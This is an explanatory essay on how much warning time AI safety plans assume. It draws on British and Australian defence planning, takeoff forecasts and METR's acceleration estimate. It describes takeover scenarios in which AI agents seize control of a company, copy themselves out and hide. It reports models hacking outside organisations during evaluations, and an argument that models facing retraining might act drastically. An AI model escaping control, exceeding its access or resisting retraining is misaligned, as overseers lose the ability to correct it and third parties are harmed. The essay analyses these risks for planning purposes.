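# How much warning AI safety plans assume before a catastrophe

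## What is warning time, and why does a safety plan depend on it?

Warning time is the time between when people could first detect a danger and when it becomes too late to prevent the harm. The term comes from military planning, where it describes how long a country would have to prepare for an attack. It matters for AI safety because most plans for preventing an AI catastrophe (such as people losing control of a powerful system, or someone using one to build a biological weapon) rely on people watching for signs of danger and acting when they see one, as plans for national defence do. Acting takes time, and few AI plans give a figure for how much, although British defence planners between the world wars did.

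### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British Cabinet told the armed services to assume, when drawing up their budgets, that Britain and its empire would fight no "great war" for ten years. Historians call this assumption the Ten Year Rule. According to Peden (2009), in *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939*, its purpose was to help the chancellor of the exchequer get the cuts he needed to balance his budget.

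The 1919 wording counted ten years from 1919. In July 1928 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated defence policy, adopted a rolling version that told planners to assume that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". Each day, the earliest war that planners had to consider moved one day further into the future. The committee was supposed to review the assumption each year, and any government department could ask to discuss it.

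*The Lean Years*, a chapter of the official history of British war production, lists what the forces had left by the mid-1930s. In 1936 the army owned 375 tanks, of which 304 were officially obsolete, and in 1937 wooden dummies stood in for the heavier tanks on manoeuvres. The factories had gone too. The Woolwich arsenal employed 65,000 people in 1918 and fewer than 7,000 by 1933. Of at least four great armament firms in 1913, one survived in 1934. So a government that relied on having plenty of warning had also made itself slower to respond, because it would have to rebuild an industry before it could rebuild an army. (The rule was not the only cause. A slump in shipbuilding and general penny-pinching did some of the damage, and some historians think the rule had little effect before about 1924.)

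The rule lasted until March 1932, despite earlier signs of danger in Europe. In the autumn of 1930 extremist parties of left and right took nearly a third of the vote in Germany. The following spring the head of the British army warned the Committee of Imperial Defence that a bloc of dissatisfied powers was forming in Europe, but the committee reaffirmed the rule that June. *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's home defences, attributes the change of mind to Japan's attack on Shanghai early in 1932. Within a month of the attack, the Chiefs of Staff had asked the government to cancel the rule.

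Rearmament did not follow at once. The government was short of money and still hoped for a disarmament treaty. It waited until November 1933 to appoint a committee on the worst gaps in the defences, received the report in February 1934, and in July 1934 adopted a programme to expand the air force by the end of 1938 or early 1939. The General Staff thought Germany might be ready for war in 1938 or 1939. (An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dates the lapse of the rule to November 1933, the month in which the Cabinet appointed that committee. The official history and Peden both give 1932.)

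### Australia gives up its ten years

Australia planned on ten years of warning for about half a century, and its officials justified the number more carefully. *Deterrence through denial* (Dibb and Brabin-Smith, 2021), written by two former senior defence department officials, traces it to strategic guidance from the early 1970s. The government published its reasoning in 1987. An invader would need ships, aircraft and transportable troops, which no country in the region had. A country would need many years to acquire such a force and learn to use it, and could not hide the process. Australia could therefore keep a small core force and expand it once a build-up began.

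The Australian Department of Defence's *2020 Defence Strategic Update* dropped the assumption as "no longer an appropriate basis for defence planning". The department's main reasons were that countries in the region now had larger forces that they could deploy quickly, and that coercion short of war was already going on. Dibb and Brabin-Smith's later article in The Strategist, *Why defence warning time requires urgent attention*, explains why having such forces shortens the warning so much. Once a country owns them, only its intentions have to change, and intentions change much faster than fleets do, probably without crossing any obvious threshold. Warning time shrank because the slow, visible build-up that Australia's intelligence analysts were supposed to watch for had already happened, not because the analysts had become worse at their jobs.

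The Australian Government's *Defence Strategic Review* (2023) confirmed the decision and replaced the ten years with three planning periods. The first ran only from 2023 to 2025 and was for whatever was most urgent. A country without warning time has to pay for readiness in advance. The 2020 update planned to invest about A$270 billion in military capability over a decade, up from about A$195 billion in the 2016 ten-year plan.

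### Warning time and response time

The Australian department defines strategic warning time as the time an adversary would need to launch a major attack once its intent is clear. An AI catastrophe may involve no adversary whose intent anyone could establish, so warning time for AI starts when the danger first becomes detectable. It ends at the *point of no return*, after which no available action prevents the catastrophe, rather than at the launch of an attack.

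That moment can come well before any visible harm. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, puts it at the day when people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, and thinks this could happen years before the milestones that forecasters usually track, such as a world economy that doubles in four years. Imagine a model that has copied itself onto computers nobody can find. It might do nothing harmful for a year, and the point of no return might still lie at the start of that year. (Influence over events can also drain away gradually, so a single point is a simplification.)

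*Response time* is what the plan needs, counted from the same start. It is the sum of three lags:

- *Detection lag* runs from when the danger becomes detectable to when someone able to act on it notices.
- *Decision lag* runs from noticing to deciding what to do.
- *Action lag* runs from the decision to the measure taking effect.

The detection lag lasts until someone able to act on the evidence sees it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. If an engineer sees an alarming log entry but has no authority to stop the model, the detection lag continues.

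A plan that relies on warning works only if its response time is less than the warning time. The difference is the *margin*:

margin = warning time − (detection lag + decision lag + action lag)

Britain had little time to spare before the Second World War, even with years of warning. The Committee of Imperial Defence heard the army's warning about six months after the German election of 1930. The government settled on its air programme a little over three years after that, and expected to finish it in another four and a half. Counted from the election, the response would take a little over eight years, and war broke out after nine. An election result is weak evidence of a war nine years away, and it may be fairer to count from early 1933, when Hitler came to power. But that shortens the warning time and the response time equally, so the margin is still well under a year. This covers only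 the air force, and it is generous to place the point of no return as late as the outbreak of war.

The three years spent deciding look like the avoidable part. Dibb and Brabin-Smith cite the political scientist Richard Betts, who studied surprise attacks and found that someone in the system had nearly always given a warning. Leaders disbelieved the warning or reacted too slowly, often because they feared, sometimes with reason, that a military response would make the crisis worse.

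The margin is the same whether the clock starts when a danger becomes detectable or when somebody notices it, as long as warning time and response time are measured from the same point. In practice they tend not to be. A planner hears that signs will appear eighteen months ahead and subtracts the time needed to decide and act, but forgets that nobody may notice the signs for a while. Measuring both from when the danger becomes detectable forces the planner to include that delay, which more frequent testing can shorten.

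Warning time also depends on which sign counts as the warning. Defence planners distinguish political warning (tension between states rises), strategic warning (the enemy builds up its forces) and tactical warning (the attack begins to move). Earlier signs give more time but are easier to dismiss. People writing an AI safety plan face the same choice. They could, for example, measure warning time from a test showing that a model could help to sabotage its developer's research, or from the first actual attempt. The plan's warning time means little until they choose a sign.

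### A worked case

Suppose a developer tests its models for some dangerous ability every three months. The danger may become detectable at any moment between two tests, so on average 1.5 months pass before a test detects it. This assumes that the tests work and that someone with authority reads the results immediately. Managers then take one month to decide on new safeguards, and engineers take three months to put them in place. The average response time is 1.5 + 1 + 3 = 5.5 months.

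If the warning time is 18 months, the margin is a comfortable 12.5 months. If AI progresses faster than the planner expected, each step from the first signs to the point of no return takes less time, so the warning time shrinks. The meetings and the engineering take as long as before, unless AI speeds them up too. The figures below are illustrative, and the last column shows what happens if the danger emerges just after a test, when the next one is a full three months away.

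| Speed of progress | Warning time (months) | Average response time (months) | Average margin (months) | Worst-case margin (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 18 | 5.5 | 12.5 | 11 |
| Twice as fast | 9 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Four times as fast | 4.5 | 5.5 | −1 | −2.5 |

At twice the expected speed, the warning time halves, but the margin falls by almost three quarters. The margin reaches zero at about 3.3 times the expected speed. At four times the expected speed, the warning time is 4.5 months, and deciding and acting take 4 of them. The plan then succeeds only if the danger emerges within the last half-month before a test, which happens one time in six.

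More frequent testing would help the plan only a little. Monthly tests would cut the average detection lag to half a month and raise the margin at four times the speed to zero. Perfect continuous testing would raise that margin to half a month. The longest delay is the three months of engineering, so a developer would gain more by building the safeguards in advance than by only testing more often.

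Sienicki and Sienicki define a similar condition, control lag, in which significant changes to AI systems come at shorter intervals than people need to assess a change and respond. They give no numbers, and they note that this inequality alone does not show that safeguards will fail, since existing restrictions may already cover the change or the developer may postpone deployment. Similarly, a plan that waits for warning fails if the margin is negative, but a safeguard that is already working when the danger appears needs no warning.

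### Why a forecast of arrival does not settle it

Public argument about AI tends to concern *when* very powerful systems will arrive. Warning time is the length of a gap, and the date of arrival says little about that length. Powerful AI might arrive in 2029 after two years of increasingly obvious trouble, or in 2045 three weeks after the first detectable sign. The plan in the worked case copes with the first and fails in the second, even though the second world had sixteen more years to get ready. (Those years are valuable for work that can begin today. They do nothing for a plan that begins when the alarm goes off.)

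Forecasts of *takeoff* are more relevant. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to surpassing top human experts in nearly everything. Forecasters disagree widely about how long takeoff would last, and a short takeoff probably means a short warning.

### Why the figure stays hidden

AI safety plans typically consist of a trigger and a measure. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper with proposals for Chinese regulators, describes the safety policies of leading AI developers as promises to take certain safety measures if a model crosses a capability threshold. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop, and a promise of this kind is an *if-then commitment*. The commitment doesn't have to specify a length of time in either the "if" or the "then".

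Part of the figure sometimes appears. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a comparison of the companies' 2025 policies (since revised), reports that Anthropic would flag a model for fuller assessment once it did four times better on certain automated tests, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The six-month threshold gives some indication of the detection lag, but not of the other two.

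Part of the reason is that thresholds are defined by capability, while lags are measured in months. A careful developer sets its threshold below the dangerous level of capability, and the distance between the two is the *safety buffer*. Dividing the buffer by the speed of progress gives the time it provides. A buffer that lasts a year at one speed lasts three months at four times that speed, even if the policy stays the same.

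A safety plan still depends on warning time even if the developer promises to halt. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk on these promises, sets out the principle that a developer without the required safeguards stops advancing its models until it has them. Halting gives the developer as long as it needs to build the safeguards, but only if it notices soon enough that a model has crossed the threshold and no rival is close behind.

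A warning-time figure that is written down can be corrected. Australia had published the reasoning behind its ten-year figure, so its officials could see in 2020 which premise had failed. But writing the figure down doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. Britain's figure came up for review every year, and the committee reaffirmed it three months before Japan invaded Manchuria.

### The kinds of plan, from minutes to years

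AI safety plans seem to need very different amounts of time. A developer that monitors a model at work and shuts it off when it misbehaves has to act within minutes, or faster if the model can do lasting damage in one step. If-then commitments seem to need months, because people have to run the tests, argue about the results and build the safeguards.

Plans that depend on governments need from days of warning, if an official already holds emergency powers, to years, if a legislature has to pass a law first. Many of these plans count on a *warning shot*, a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt action against a larger danger. The attack on Shanghai was a warning shot for Britain, which dropped the Ten Year Rule within weeks but then took more than two years to decide what to do next.

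International agreements to limit AI development have to survive a *breakout*, a secret advance by one of the parties. The others must discover it and respond before its lead becomes decisive, which probably gives them weeks or months. Nuclear inspectors already work to similar deadlines. Safety research that is meant to catch up once the dangers become clear seems to need at least months, and more likely years. Public defences, such as repairing vulnerable software or stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic, also seem to need years. The time available for them is the *adaptation buffer*, the period between a capability first appearing at a leading developer and its becoming widely available.

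## How quickly could AI progress run from first signs of danger to loss of control?

Estimates of how long takeoff would last range from minutes to decades. Many of the best-known forecasts instead estimate when AI will reach some milestone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that people who talk about how much time is left may mean the time until an AI system has a certain ability, until the point of no return, or until a takeover that everyone can see. These periods all start today, whereas warning time starts at the first sign of danger.

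### Early arguments about takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted AI takeoffs by how long it would take to get from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These durations are close to warning times, and Bostrom chose them by what people could do in each. In a slow takeoff, governments could try a policy and replace it if it failed. In a moderate one, they could respond but would have little time to test anything. In a fast one, people might not notice anything unusual until it was too late, and the outcome would depend on preparations they had already made. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was the least likely, because an AI that did most of the work of improving itself would get better at that work with each improvement.

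In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson and a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, argued that AI capabilities could jump suddenly. Part of his argument was based on human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet only humans built cities and rockets. He took this as evidence that a modest change in design can make an enormous practical difference. He added that people have never been able to redesign their own brains, while an AI could rewrite itself and use each gain to find the next. On this view, progress might look unremarkable until shortly before the jump, so a plan that relied on warning signs would get almost no warning.

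Paul Christiano, who had helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay called *Takeoff speeds*. Many people are trying to build useful AI, he argued, so before anyone builds a system that transforms the world, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that transforms it slightly less. He thought evolution was a poor guide to how AI would progress because it had not been selecting for the ability to invent technology, whereas AI developers select for usefulness all along. By the test he proposed, a takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That is still extremely fast, since the world economy takes more than two decades to double at its present growth of about 3% a year. A gradual takeoff would give years of increasingly obvious signs.

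### How AI could speed up AI research

Most forecasts of a short takeoff rely on a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them even more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI might start out equivalent to a hundred thousand expert AI researchers, and how this software workforce might then grow by many orders of magnitude.

When AI speeds up AI research, progress can either accelerate or slow down. If each round of improvement makes AI twice as fast at research, but the next round needs 1.5 times as much work because the easy ideas have gone, then a first round of 12 months is followed by rounds of nine and about seven months. If each round instead makes AI 1.5 times as fast while the work doubles, the rounds take 12, 16 and about 21 months. AI still speeds up research in the second case, but not by enough to offset the extra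 work. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is over which case is closer to the truth.

A shortage of computing power can also slow the loop. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips, and the supply of chips grows only as fast as companies can make and install them. Human machine-learning researchers already spend days waiting for experiments to finish, and a researcher who thinks ten times as fast would still have to wait. Similarly, Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, points out that if everything except coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. If researchers used to spend half their time on other work, output can at most double, even if AI writes all the code instantly.

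### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For years nobody outside the leading companies could measure how strong the loop was. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an attempt to do so from inside one of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept a small team at the company from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own list of what it examined, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. It took no payment, though Anthropic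 let it use Anthropic's AI for free for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

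METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

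The public evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give a pace from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Scores are also approaching the maximum on the benchmarks, which consist mostly of tasks with clear right answers, so the gains may not carry over to messier work.

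METR had stronger evidence, but readers cannot see it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, among other material. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but without the redacted evidence, the public has to decide how far to trust its judgement.

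A doubling of overall progress may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it would take a much larger change in researchers' productivity. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.) Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI improves through more training compute and through better methods. Compute growth did not speed up, so methods must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast.
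2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, and getting two to three times the output from the same chips takes four to nine times the work.
3. Researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas faster, which pushes the figure up to around ten.

Staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits, although people don't judge their own productivity very reliably. If Cotra is right, slow experiments and harder ideas have already been slowing the loop, and progress doubled anyway. It is much less clear whether they will slow it more from here. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but most of the analysis behind that finding is redacted.

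METR estimates how fast AI is progressing. The estimate doesn't give a date or a warning time, but it changes the calculations for any plan that assumed the old speed. In the worked case above, doubling the speed cut the developer's average margin from 12.5 months to 3.5.

Outsiders also took some time to learn of the change. Nearly four months after 15 July, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of that date posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still read the chart as a single step up followed by the old rate of progress. That reading is hard to sustain once the unreleased models are included. A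 forecasting researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) named heavy internal-only use of very advanced systems as a sign of a fast takeoff. People outside the company would find that hard to observe.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published new estimates. The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. When they wrote it, 2027 was their single most likely year and their median dates were somewhat later, but they had since moved to later dates. As recently as August 2026, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The group defines a superhuman AI researcher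 roughly as AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on the AI than employ the world's best without any AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used several methods to update their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and all now expect that milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

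| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how many research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
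| Use a simple model of the feedback loop by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's own model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the methods share much of their evidence. Several use data or staff reports from Anthropic, and most extend a trend that is about a year old. The group's own model had also been far off. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at under 4%. That is a reason to doubt the model, and a filtered version of it gives the earliest date in the table. That version gives a later date if its runs must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May. The group looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

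The model may also have been closer than it seems, and METR's estimate may be too high. If Anthropic's true pace is 1.3 times the old one, which would not surprise METR, AI accounts for only about a 1.2-fold speed-up. Mowshowitz, who generally expects fast progress, agrees with the shift towards earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

These forecasts all give dates rather than the time between milestones. Still, the group gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. If its members expect AI to take over research during 2027, they must consider it quite plausible that this far more general system will follow within months.

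### The shape of an 18-month takeoff

The AI Futures Project has separately estimated that takeoff at full speed would last a year and a half, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts in virtually all cognitive work. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds that estimate into an economic model. Capability runs from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end, and its growth at any moment is

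speed of progress = research productivity × √(compute used for research)

Compute doubles every six months. Research productivity also rises with capability: given the same compute, the AI at the end of takeoff does research ten times as fast as the AI at the start. Both accelerate progress, so it starts slowly and finishes very fast.

In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper about pacts between rival countries, AI covers the first half of the capability range in about 15 months and the second half in about three. Gan assumes that three quarters of the accumulated risk of losing control falls in those last three months.

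| Part of the capability range | Time it takes (months) | Time left when it begins (months) | Share of total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.0 | 18.0 | 9% |
| Second quarter | 4.1 | 7.0 | 16% |
| Third quarter | 1.9 | 2.9 | 27% |
| Last quarter | 1.0 | 1.0 | 48% |

Someone living through this would find it hard to judge how much time was left. The first quarter of the range takes 11 months, and the remaining three quarters take seven months in total. At the initial pace, they would take 33.

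The developer in the worked case takes 5.5 months on average to respond. This example generously assumes that the point of no return comes only at the end of takeoff. If the danger becomes detectable when AI is a quarter of the way along, the safeguards arrive 1.5 months before takeoff ends. If it becomes detectable halfway, they arrive 2.6 months too late. The plan works only if the danger becomes detectable in the first 12.5 months, by which time AI has covered slightly less than a third of the range. The signs that people find convincing probably come later than that, since more capable systems do more alarming things.

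A safeguard that took effect immediately would still help a great deal at the halfway point. Gan's scenario uses a 75% chance of catastrophe over the whole takeoff, taken from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The chance of catastrophe in the first 15 months is about 29%. If none has happened by then, the chance of one in the remaining three months is about 65%. Waiting until halfway might therefore be tolerable for a developer that could stop at once, but useless for one that first had to meet to decide what to do.

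A longer takeoff helps less than its length suggests, because almost all the extra time comes in the early part, when there is least to observe. Under the same equations, a 36-month takeoff still covers the second half of the range in only about four months.

Gan's scenario is illustrative, and the numbers depend on his assumptions. The tenfold rise in research productivity matters most for the timing. Without it, the second half of an 18-month takeoff would last nearly seven months, and the developer's plan would just about work if a sign at the midpoint triggered it. The split of the hazard is also an assumption, and nobody has measured it. But any takeoff driven by a strengthening feedback loop will leave less time at the end than at the beginning, and plans that wait for clear signs rely on the time at the end.

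### Christiano in 2026

Christiano's change of mind attracted attention because he had been a leading voice for a gradual takeoff. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that developers would make it safe. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published in September 2026, put the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that these figures express his beliefs and do not come from a model. Ten weeks later, after METR's report, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers did not slow down to take precautions. He also spoke of a severe risk even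 within the next 6 to 12 months and gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario from the interview. A large group of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and eventually overthrow the government. In a scenario like this, the point of no return could come while the agents are still inside the company, well before the public sees anything.

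Most of Christiano's numbers are probabilities of an event by a certain date, but his September statement also gives something closer to a warning time. He wrote that once AI can do all of AI research, the next six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence. A developer that treated full automation as its warning sign might therefore have six months to act, and the plan in the worked case takes five and a half months. He is very unsure when full automation will come and thinks it could be anywhere from several months to several years away.

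He also expects the response to be slow. He thinks companies' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong, and that a company that held back a dangerous system might still have it, or the method for building it, stolen. He therefore wants developers to pause work on better algorithms before they have a clear sign of danger. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that they should stop "right now".

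If superintelligence arrived within a year, it would probably fail Christiano's 2018 test for a gradual takeoff, because world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. His argument that weaker systems come first may still hold. Weaker systems have appeared and alarmed people, but they may have come too late to be much use to a slow plan. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at around early 2028 and complains that most people doing nontechnical AI safety work are pursuing strategies unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months.

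### The case for years or decades

Other researchers think there may be much more time before transformative AI arrives. The philosopher Toby Ord argues for "broad timelines". He thinks the evidence cannot narrow the arrival to a few years, so a sensible forecast gives real weight both to the near future and to dates decades away. Ord is estimating when AI will arrive, so his forecast does not tell us how long the warning would be.

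In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new method has to become a usable product, and then organisations have to rearrange their work around it, which they do slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this account, people would have years to see problems and fix them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and explain why they find it hard to find a middle ground between their view and AI 2027.

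Slow adoption elsewhere would not necessarily slow a loop that runs inside one company. Narayanan addressed this possibility in September 2026, after Anthropic published data on how much of its research AI now does. He argued that automating tasks is a long way from automating the whole process of research, and that even a fully automated process need not make progress faster. His precedent is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need people and ship only moderately faster. He expects the same in research, with AI doing the tasks people can specify and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work between them. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive over time while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down.

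METR's report came out two months later and counts against part of this, since it found faster progress as well as more automated tasks. But it found the faster progress mainly on benchmarks, which may overstate AI's abilities. The futurist Ramez Naam had already made a sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compared forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Extrapolations from benchmark scores were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, and the lengths in the AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times too high for both. Naam and METR could both be right, since he measured how capable AI is on real work and METR measured how fast it is improving. But he also found that the length of the tasks AI could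 do at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which is harder to reconcile with a takeoff already under way.

Narayanan says his argument for a long warning depends on people remaining part of the research process, because they slow it down and can see what is going on. He thinks a closed loop, in which AI improves AI with nobody involved, could change this, and that regulators should target such loops.

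## Will the danger be noticed when it first becomes detectable?

A long takeoff helps a safety plan only if somebody notices the early signs, and that can take months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests, in the earliest cases in April 2026. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It had found all three by the following day. Evidence of the April cases had been in the test records for 12 to 16 weeks. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

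That is about the worst-case detection lag in the worked case, where the developer tests its models every three months. But more frequent tests would not have helped Anthropic, because the tests had already produced the evidence and nobody had searched the records for this problem.

People can also see a reading and not know what it means. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI companies to OceanGate, which took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic. OceanGate fitted its submersible with sensors to detect hull damage. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the strain readings changed permanently.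 Nobody at the company recognised an emergency. Eleven months later the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that measurements are of little use without a theory of which ones indicate danger, and that AI researchers have no such theory. OceanGate also had a warning from its director of marine operations, who told managers in 2018 that monitoring alone was not enough, and the company fired him.

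### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky made a broader argument in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Many people then thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was too far away for safety work to be useful yet. He replied that they were in effect proposing to wait for a sign, and that no sign would convince everyone.

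Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. He thinks people don't want to look panicky, so they glance at the others, who are also trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. The alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

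Eliezer Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect no equivalent of a fire alarm for AGI. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know even less. AI researchers also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels with today's tools, and work at the frontier always feels hard.

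A sceptic can always respond to an impressive AI result by saying that the task was easier than it looked. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that a computer can play chess well without much general intelligence. Yudkowsky therefore thought that there would be warning signs, but that people would argue about them until the last years or months.

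By late 2026, one of Yudkowsky's predictions looks wrong. He thought people would be embarrassed to say even that AGI was ten or fifteen years away until the signs were blatant, but a member of OpenAI's board now gives one-in-three odds of superintelligence within a year. Yudkowsky might answer that the signs are blatant and that it is now very late. The prediction that people would continue to disagree has held up better. Christiano and Narayanan have both followed the past year's progress closely and draw almost opposite conclusions from it.

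The argument is also about the arrival of AGI, but a safety plan can use a narrower sign, such as a model passing a particular test of hacking ability. One reader of the essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. A developer that decides in advance how it will respond to a test result is practising in a similar way, and it doesn't need the rest of the world to agree on what the result means.

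### Will there be a warning shot?

A visible accident might persuade people who wouldn't be convinced by any test result. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives four reasons to think such accidents are more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a model that expected to lose its current goals might try something drastic before it was ready. Models' abilities are also uneven, and one that is excellent at hacking may misjudge its chances of getting away with it. A slow or stalling takeoff leaves more time for small failures. Finally, lesser cases of scheming and other unexpected behaviour have already happened and influenced the debate. The post claims only that the probability is not trivial, and adds that governments may act after seeing a failure even if they wouldn't act on a forecast.

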